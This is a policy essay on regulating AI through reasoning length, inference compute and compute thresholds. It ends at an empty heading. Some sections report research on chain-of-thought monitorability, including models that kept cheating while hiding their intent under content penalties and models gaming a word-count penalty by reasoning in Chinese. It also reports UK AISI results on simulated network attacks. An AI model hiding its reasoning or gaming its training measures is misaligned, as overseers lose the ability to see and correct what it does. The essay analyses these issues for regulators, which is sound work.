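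A regulator could copy the developers and forbid repetition, but it would need to read the reasoning chains, and a model can also pad them with text that doesn't repeat. A company that charges by the token would have little reason to object to padding, because its customers would pay for the extra reasoning, although a company that charges a flat subscription would bear the cost itself.

### Rules that penalise long reasoning

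A rule that attached duties or costs to long reasoning would encourage companies to shorten it. How much accuracy they lose depends on how well they shorten it. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a simple penalty per token cut a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also reports that naively combining a length penalty with a reward for correct answers often makes models worse. But in *DLER* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues cut output length by over 70% and still beat the accuracy of earlier methods. They used the simplest penalty, cutting off answers that run too long, and blame the usual losses on poor training technique. A skilled developer could probably meet a token limit without losing much ability, at least on the mathematics-style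 problems that these studies mostly use.

Accuracy tests can miss other kinds of damage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared models before and after several kinds of shortening. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and for a version trained with the L1 method to reach an exact length:

| Test | Original | Shortened |
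|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Completion of harmful multi-step tasks | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions in 29 languages answered correctly | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 75.8% | 79.0% |

A company that checked only the last two rows would conclude that the shorter model was better. The damage also varies. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 left safety almost unchanged but reduced the share of unanswerable questions recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. Zeng and colleagues also devised a training method that accounts for safety. It shortened chains by 19.3% with much smaller losses, and on one model it raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 71.5% to 82.2%. Shortening therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but a rule that counts only tokens gives a company no reason to choose the safer method.

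Companies could also split the reasoning into several shorter chains. DLER's 7-billion-parameter model writes several short answers in parallel, and it achieves 28% higher accuracy than a comparable DeepSeek model while responding faster. A limit on the length of a single chain would favour this design, regardless of how much computation the chains used in total.

The most worrying response would be for developers to move the reasoning out of text altogether, because overseers could then no longer read it. Systems that reason in internal vectors typically use only about ten steps that could count as tokens, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), and *Thinking in Latents* (2026) describes designs that output nothing but the final answer. Developers already have a commercial reason to do this, since it makes answers faster and cheaper. *Selective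 Latent Thinking* presents its poor results with a length penalty as an argument for compressing reasoning into vectors instead. A legal burden on tokens would add to the incentive, and a burden on FLOP might too, because fewer steps usually means less computation.

### Pressure on length and pressure on content

Training a model on the content of its chain of thought can make the chain less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised models for chains that revealed cheating. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues' summary, the models kept cheating but hid their intent. A length rule doesn't penalise any particular thought, so it might not have this effect, but it might also remove the sentences that an overseer most needs.

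The evidence on whether penalizing length alone makes reasoning harder to monitor is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that it would and confirmed this in toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, but their models learned to game the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because the software counted words by the spaces between them, which Chinese doesn't use.

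Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the most direct test, since they pressured models to shorten their reasoning in three ways: a hard limit, a requested length, and a reward for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same question. Monitors could still detect most influences in the shortened chains, but the chains usually became less useful for predicting what the model would do on similar questions. This decline was significant in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. It was absent in three others and reversed in one, where rewarding Qwen3-8B for relative brevity cut its chains by 65% and made them slightly more useful for prediction.

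In one example, a model's chains stayed readable but became less useful. The original Olmo model, asked to predict diabetes from patients' records, answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest. In its chains, it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, it answered yes in 91% of its attempts on diabetic patients, about half of those on prediabetic patients and a quarter of those on patients with normal glucose. It still treated raised glucose as the main risk factor in its chains, but its answers no longer reliably matched patients' glucose levels.

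In the medical test described earlier, heavy shortening hid the misleading remark's influence in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's chains that reached the answer the remark favoured, the share that seemed to ignore the remark rose from 6% to 40% under the tightest length target. With a smaller Qwen model, more chains mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, with nothing to show the monitor that it had caused the answer.

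*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found an effect in the other direction. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on answer length. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. They suggest that longer limits encourage diffuse and redundant reasoning. The result comes from a single small model and concerns limits during training, whereas OpenAI's finding that longer chains are easier to monitor concerns length when a model is in use.

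On this evidence, moderate pressure on length is much less harmful than pressure on content. The damage occurs mostly when training cuts reasoning chains far below the model's usual length, which is also where a strict legal limit would apply the most pressure. All the detailed evidence comes from small open models.

### Therapy by the minute

US nursing homes are a well-documented example of what happens when payment depends on time. From 1998 until October 2019, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid skilled nursing facilities largely according to how much therapy they gave each patient. The top payment band began at 720 minutes over seven days, and the band below it at 500. In 2013, according to the trade publication McKnight's, the top band paid an average of $560 a day and the next one $445. Going from 719 minutes to 720 therefore raised the payment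 by about $115 a day.

Facilities learned to provide just enough therapy to pass the 720-minute threshold. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reported in *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends* (2014) that the share of patient assessments showing between 720 and 739 minutes rose from 5% in 2005 to 33% in 2013. Rahman, White and colleagues studied 201,084 patients with hip fractures in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (2022), and found that before the 2019 reform, more than 55% received just enough therapy for the top payment band.

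The reform based payment on patients' condition instead. The clusters at the thresholds disappeared, and patients received about 13% fewer minutes of therapy. Their chance of returning to hospital and their ability to manage daily activities when they left did not measurably change. Facilities seem to have provided many of the earlier minutes more to reach the payment thresholds than to help patients.

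In a later study of 3.5 million stays, *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, Prusynski, Humbert and colleagues (2026) found that the reform as a whole raised patients' chances of going home and staying there by one percentage point. But they estimate that the drop in therapy alone lowered those chances by 4.3 points, and that other changes more than offset it. The estimate assumes that the study adjusted for every important difference between patients who got more therapy and those who got less. Healthier patients can often manage more therapy, so the true effect may be smaller.

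The comparison with reasoning holds even if therapy volume did matter. Therapy generally helps patients and reasoning generally helps models, but the payment rule counted the minutes a patient needed the same as those added to reach a payment threshold. A minimum number of reasoning tokens would have the same problem and would be cheaper to meet, since a facility at least had to employ a therapist.

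### What it costs to game each measure

A defender of reasoning counts could reply that companies game every measure, and evidence from Medicare's replacement supports this. Rahman and colleagues found that the share of hip-fracture patients recorded as short of breath rose from 11.2% to 17.7% after the reform, though the patients' age and physical abilities had barely changed. HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports that the agency has since asked for comments on how to deal with upcoding, the practice of recording patients as sicker than they are to get higher payments. Developers can also game training compute by designing models to stay just below a threshold.

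Some measures are much harder to game than others. To lower its training count, a developer has to train with less computation. With otherwise similar methods, this usually produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the threshold is meant to exempt. The developer also has to choose how much computation to use before the model exists, and can't revise the figure for each customer afterwards.

Changing reasoning length takes little compute by comparison. Suppose a company repeats L1's 700 training steps on a model with 100 billion active parameters, using 128 questions per step, 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. This takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.2% of the EU's threshold of 10^25, assuming about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token (2 to generate it and 6 to train on it). The company could then set the length of every answer separately. It might not need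 to train at all, because an effort setting or an instruction to be concise also changes the length.

A developer that stays under a training compute threshold by training less gives up some of its model's ability, but a provider that trains its model to stay under a token limit may keep nearly all of it. The model may instead refuse fewer harmful requests, or leave out text that would let an overseer see why it answered as it did.

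## Inference compute as a trigger for legal duties

A compute threshold determines which developers owe legal duties before anyone has examined what their models can do. The thresholds now in force are based on training compute. If developers can get the same ability from less training and more inference, these thresholds will exempt models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

### The thresholds in force

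The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The Act also provides for updating the threshold as technology changes. Ord says the Commission's AI Office can also designate a model because of its capabilities.

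California's SB 53 sets its training-compute threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that an earlier version set this figure at $100 million. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

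*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these (trained on their outputs) if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

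Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the standard defence of training-compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but the best first filter available. They said regulators should use it to decide which models to examine more closely, not what safeguards a model needs. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, give four reasons for using training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training and know it before release. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. They recommend a threshold that covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

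Inference compute could undermine the first of these reasons. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now gain capability during inference.

### Ord's argument

Ord's case that inference undermines training thresholds has four premises:

1. A training threshold works only as long as training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.
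2. A model can do more when someone spends more compute running it.
3. The gain can be large enough to raise a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it.
4. Somebody would pay for that much inference, at least for a few important tasks.

If all four hold, a law that counts only training compute will exempt some models that are as capable as the ones it covers. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute. Every threshold in force lies between these two amounts of training compute.

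The first premise follows from how proxies work, and the accuracy results for larger budgets support the second. The fourth is also plausible, because the extra compute doesn't have to go to every request. A company couldn't afford 10,000 times more compute on all of them, but Ord suggests that someone could use 100,000 times more on a very small share of tasks. A criminal group trying to make a weapon might care about only one task.

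That leaves the third premise, which depends on how much inference makes up for a given amount of training and whether the gains from adding inference continue far enough.

### How much inference replaces training

Ord cites a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI that multiplying inference compute by 10 helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 3 to 10. Ord's example falls within this range. In it, multiplying inference compute by 10,000, which is four factors of 10, replaces multiplying training compute by 1,000, so each factor of 10 in inference is worth a factor of about 5.6 in training.

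Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate in August 2026 from published results on several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and worked out how many tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, while a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million.

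Ruiloba Portilla gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is only 1.16 orders. The 1.4 may be a miscopied 14. The gap between the two rates grows with each order of training that inference has to replace. The table shows how much more inference each rate implies for Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27, assuming that the rate stays constant.

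| Basis | Orders of inference per order of training | Extra inference to replace 1,000 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 1 | 1,000 times |
| GPQA figures, recomputed | 1.16 | 3,000 times |
| Ord's example | 1.33 | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 16,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 2 | 1,000,000 times |

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord hardly differ on the exchange rate between inference and training compute, although Ruiloba Portilla presents the data as weakening Ord's argument. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between the stated and recomputed figures, and by the recomputed figure, Ord slightly underestimated how well inference substitutes for training. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models with ten times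 their training compute, a rate of about 1.

None of these rates is precise. The training-compute groups in the GPQA comparison are each half an order of magnitude wide, so two models from groups nominally one order apart could differ by between half an order and one and a half orders. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3. For most closed models, the training-compute figures are also estimates by outsiders, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that their errors are large enough to affect the ratio.

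The factor of 14.4 is also a ratio of tokens rather than FLOP. Models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use fewer FLOP per token. By the usual rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. If so, generating 14.4 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. Staying under a training threshold and making up for it with inference might then take less compute than the token ratio suggests.

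### Whether the gains continue

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla mainly disagree about how far a model can keep improving at these rates. Scores in Ruiloba Portilla's data eventually level off, so the exchange rate can't be constant. As a smaller model approaches its limit, each gain takes more tokens than the last, and beyond the limit no amount of inference makes up for the missing training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this limit, which is set by training compute, "slightly" undermines the worry that a 10^24 model could perform like a 10^27 one.

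Ord accepts that current methods often reach plateaus that no amount of extra compute can overcome. He expects companies to push these plateaus further out, and points to OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can keep improving across that whole range of compute.

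Ruiloba Portilla's data give Ord some support because newer models can usually benefit from more tokens. The gain per token has shown no consistent trend, and the data are too limited to tell whether returns are diminishing more slowly for models with the same training compute.

The tests may also be the wrong ones for judging danger. Ruiloba Portilla looked at single runs of each test and left out methods that sample many attempts and filter them. The gains from those methods last longest when software can check each attempt, as WybeCoder's developers found with machine-checked proofs. Ord also expects inference to help most where a solution is objectively verifiable. Breaking into a computer system is such a task because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but designing a pathogen isn't, at least without a laboratory. A regulator worried about cyberattacks therefore has more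 reason to accept Ord's third premise than the GPQA results suggest.

The claim that extra inference compute can improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute is fairly well supported. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on certain tests, reasoning models perform as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. A gain equivalent to a thousandfold increase remains speculative for most tasks. Even a tenfold gain matters, though, because the EU's and California's training compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

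### Counting inference directly

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo has proposed the simplest response, which is to count all compute, whether a developer uses it to train a model or to run it. This would remove the incentive to move compute from one stage to the other, but it would give odd results whether the law counted a model's total use or each task separately.

If a law counts a model's total inference compute across all users, popular models cross the threshold because many people use them. In the earlier example, a service with 250 million users reached 10^25 FLOP in a day without its model becoming more capable.

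Measuring compute per task has the opposite problem. Each 20,000-token answer in that example took 4 × 10^15 FLOP. Using 100,000 times as much on a single task, as Ord imagines, would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or two billion tokens. That is 1/25,000 of the EU's training threshold. A per-task threshold low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary work. For example, a software company with 400 coding agents, each using five million tokens on its part of a large job, would also use two billion tokens.

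Under SB 53, when the California Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law applies, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for judging an inference-compute trigger, which does badly on all three. A developer doesn't know before release how much compute its customers will use. Working out the total for a task means adding up the compute used across all the requests and agents involved. Outsiders can't yet check the counts that companies report.

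A law triggered by inference compute would have to place duties on the people who run models or on the cloud companies that rent them chips. Under such a law, a customer might trigger the duties by running a model 50,000 times. A developer can't test a model before release in response to something a customer does a year later, and if the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

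A better trigger would count the inference compute a provider offers instead of what its customers use. The provider knows its highest effort setting and token limits before release, and a regulator can look them up. But customers can exceed these limits by repeating requests, and a provider could avoid the duties by lowering its limits while still letting customers repeat requests.

### Adjusting the training threshold

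Ord suggests having two training thresholds. The higher one, at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, would apply to all models. A lower one, perhaps 10^24, would apply to models that developers have trained further to use long reasoning. This doesn't require measuring inference compute, because a developer knows before release whether it trained a model to reason at length and can say so in the same document that reports the training compute.

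Ord himself objects that two thresholds add complexity and blur a clear boundary. Another objection is that, by late 2026, training for long reasoning is standard for leading models, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them and the higher one would rarely matter. In practice, the proposal now amounts to a general threshold of 10^24, a hundred times below California's. A gain worth one order of magnitude would justify a much smaller reduction.

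Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting a model's training figure for the training compute that extra inference saves. One way to do this would be

adjusted training compute = actual training compute × k^(1/r)

where k is the factor by which inference exceeds a normal level and r is the exchange rate, in orders of inference per order of training. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and runs it with ten times the normal inference. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4, the adjusted figure is 7.8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. At the recomputed rate of 1.16 it is 1.1 × 10^25, just above. A slip in one researcher's arithmetic would decide whether the developer owed any duties.

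Regulators could write a rate into the rule, as they do with other rough conversion factors, but a fixed reduction in the threshold would be about as accurate and much harder to dispute. The rate also varies by task, and k depends on a normal amount of inference, which Pistillo and Villalobos's baseline doesn't define convincingly.

### Triggers based on ability or on the company

A law could instead impose duties based on what a model can do. Ord suggests relying more on tests of specific capabilities that give the model a large inference budget. The EU could do this under the existing Act, but Ord says California could not under SB 53. A capability trigger takes inference into account without setting a legal threshold for it, because the test would reveal a model that becomes dangerous after long reasoning.

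The weakness of the tests is that nobody can run them until the model exists, and somebody first has to decide which models to test. Training compute is useful for that decision, the role Heim and Koessler gave it, even if it is a poor final measure. The two triggers therefore work better together, with a training compute threshold to select models for testing and the tests to determine which duties follow.

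Another alternative is to base duties on company size. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold may make sense. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a 10^26 FLOP training run alongside several signs of company size, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI.

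A company can't easily evade financial tests by shifting compute between training and inference, because its revenue stays the same. These tests also cover models that a company uses only internally. Ord sees this as a reason to consider regulating companies rather than models, because a developer could use inference to make its best models much stronger without outsiders knowing.

But they miss small groups with capable models. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Inference scaling is one way that could happen, since a small group can download an open-weight model and spend heavily on inference for a few tasks. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*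 (2026), recommends mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. If California adopted them, the basic duties would no longer depend on any threshold.

Finally, a law could leave inference at deployment out of the count. Erben and colleagues' definition would do this because it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions, and customers' requests don't update those parameters. This approach is practical because a developer must know whether it has to notify anyone before customers use the model. A regulator can still account for the ability that inference adds by setting a lower training threshold or testing models with large inference budgets.

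### Inference that produces training data

Inference already counts in one situation, when a developer uses it to make a better model. Ord describes how a developer can have a model reason at length to produce better answers than it could give quickly, then train a new model to give answers of that quality without the long reasoning. The developer then repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other, calling the model thousands of times to search through possible moves. Training then brought the model's immediate choices closer to the ones it had made after searching. After 40 days, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The compute used for search during training had also improved the model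 itself, which reached 3,055, a professional level, without any search.

Counting inference only at deployment would be the wrong remedy here. The final model could give strong answers in a few tokens, so its usage records would show little compute. Only a count that includes inference used during development would capture the compute used to produce the model's ability.

Whether such a process works for language models in general is uncertain. Ord notes that it might plateau quickly or succeed only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a lab make it work. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for it increasingly favourable. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year at the median, though a different average that excludes one group of models gives 27. Developers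 have also been training smaller models for a given amount of training compute, which makes generating text cheaper. Neither trend proves that any company is running the full loop.

It is hard to decide how much of this inference a legal threshold should count. A recital of the EU AI Act includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including generating synthetic data (training data written by a model). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat synthetic data generation as training compute. Erben and colleagues use narrower wording, which covers only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". One could argue either way about whether writing a training example contributes directly, but an example the developer discards contributes to no update.

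Discarded examples can make up most of the total. Suppose that a model answers each question 16 times and the developer trains it only on the best answer. For each token that the developer keeps, it spends 32 FLOP per active parameter on generating (16 times 2) and 6 on training, if the answers are equally long. If the training part comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total depends on the definition:

| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
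|---|---|---|
| Training on the kept answers | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus generating the kept answers | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus generating the discarded answers | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting the discarded answers makes the most sense, because the quality of the training data comes from choosing the best of 16 answers. SB 53 leaves more room for dispute than the EU Act because its definition names reinforcement learning, which normally involves generating many attempts, but doesn't mention synthetic data for the original training run.

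Even a complete count of compute would not ensure oversight. Ord points out that the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A company could keep its strongest model for internal use and go on improving it without that oversight.

Some inference contributes to the next model without producing training data, as when AI agents write a developer's code or plan its experiments. This compute neither updates a model nor serves a customer. California legislators are now considering a rule on this kind of compute. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in December 2026. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, in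 which AI develops more powerful versions of itself. It targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

A cap like this would presumably have to include inference, since agents use inference to do research. It avoids several problems with a per-request trigger, because it applies to a few named companies and regulators can compare a company's total compute with the number of chips it owns or rents. Regulators would have more trouble checking what share of that compute goes to research. The same coding agent might work on a customer's product in the morning and on the training software for the next model in the afternoon, and the company itself would classify those hours.

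### The dispute over 10^25

In the US, the argument in late 2026 has been over where to set the training compute threshold. Anthropic turned its framework into a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it the next day for classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

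Safety advocates thought the bill too weak. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He addressed how far the bill should override state law, how the government could block a model, and what level of risk should count. He also agreed that the draft could be improved. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

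Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November, arguing that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms and independent developers, to the benefit of established companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading frontier models at around 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed cutoff.

Sacks has a point about cost, since a well-funded startup can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. But the framework Anthropic published in June also has financial tests. A startup that trained a model of that size would have no duties under it until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion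 on research and development. As long as a bill keeps those tests, most of Silicon Valley would have to grow a lot before falling under it.

The 10^27 figure also fits poorly with a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few could still be much larger, possibly including the strongest. But if McCandlish is right, most of a leading company's 2026 models fall below California's 10^26 threshold and exceed a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten.

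That would be a serious gap in SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it had trained one model above the compute threshold, but most of its 2026 models would not count as frontier models. Ord's argument may partly explain this, since long reasoning lets a model do more with the same training. Better data and training methods have the same effect, and McCandlish's statement doesn't distinguish between these causes.

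Lawmakers don't need to separate them either, because the remedy is to lower the training threshold, whatever allows models to do more with less training. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover every Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, without anyone having to count the tokens those models use after training.

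## Inference budgets as a condition of safety tests

A law can use training compute to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities, but the test results will depend on the inference budget, meaning the most tokens, attempts, time or money that testers let the model use on a task. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a rule required extra safeguards for models that succeed at least 20% of the time, this model would need them only if testers used the larger budget.

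Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi's poster *The Inference Gap* describes three gaps in laws built around training. The first is that models' reasoning is opaque to auditors. The second, "threshold decoupling", is the problem Ord describes. Piochi's example is DeepSeek R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. The third, "evaluation staleness", matters most for safety tests. It means that a test at one inference budget doesn't describe a model that people later run at a higher one.

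A safety test result can become outdated even if the model isn't retrained. The provider might add a higher effort setting, or customers might build agents that call the model hundreds of times. Piochi proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the maximum inference budget the provider offers. This would be better than testing at default settings, but Piochi's poster defines that maximum per call, which doesn't limit the total for a task. In one set of UK AISI tests, each call could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, while a single attempt at a task could use up to 30 million tokens in total.

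The poster overstates the scale of inference when it suggests that an agent's inference on a task can exceed the compute used to train its model. Five hundred calls of 20,000 tokens each, at the 4 × 10^15 FLOP per call in the earlier example, use 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of R1's training compute. Inference can still change a test result while using far less compute than training.

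### Scores at larger budgets

UK AISI and Irregular tested models on some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. On UK AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from larger budgets because they tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes.

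The effect is clearest on long tasks. One UK AISI test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with larger budgets, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated network had no active defences and the models started with access to it, so these results don't show that the models could attack a well-defended company.

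Small budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The larger figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

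UK AISI nevertheless keeps a 2.5-million-token cap for its trend estimates. Without the cap, recent models solve nearly every task, so their time horizons cannot be calculated. A constant cap also makes models from different years comparable. These are good reasons to use a small budget for tracking progress, but a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous needs a larger one.

Larger budgets make much less difference on some tests outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over results at the usual limit.

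| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
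| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the limits were already generous. On HealthBench, however, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

Even on HealthBench, though, how the models used their tokens mattered. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro by only about 3 points. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the gain is useful only to someone who can recognise a good answer. Feedback mattered too. On Humanity's Last Exam,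 a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 8.3 points when they weren't. A rule that sets a token limit for a test therefore also has to specify the number of attempts and the feedback.

METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, provides some evidence against ever larger budgets. In its late-2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget yet. The model used them productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. METR also warns against comparing raw token totals between models, since it set the budget so high partly because OpenAI's interface made the testing software use more tokens per action. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its testers now run each task six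 times up to a token and time limit, then check whether the budget was sufficient. A law could require that check without fixing a number of tokens.

Some public tests already report cost alongside the score. ARC Prize runs tests of abstract puzzles that are easy for most people. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first of these in 2024, but that percentage doesn't show how much the answers cost. On the harder second test, the best competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for the current test, plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. These lines typically level off, as the scores on general benchmarks did in Ruiloba Portilla's data. The same kind of chart would suit a test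 of dangerous abilities.

### What the EU Code requires

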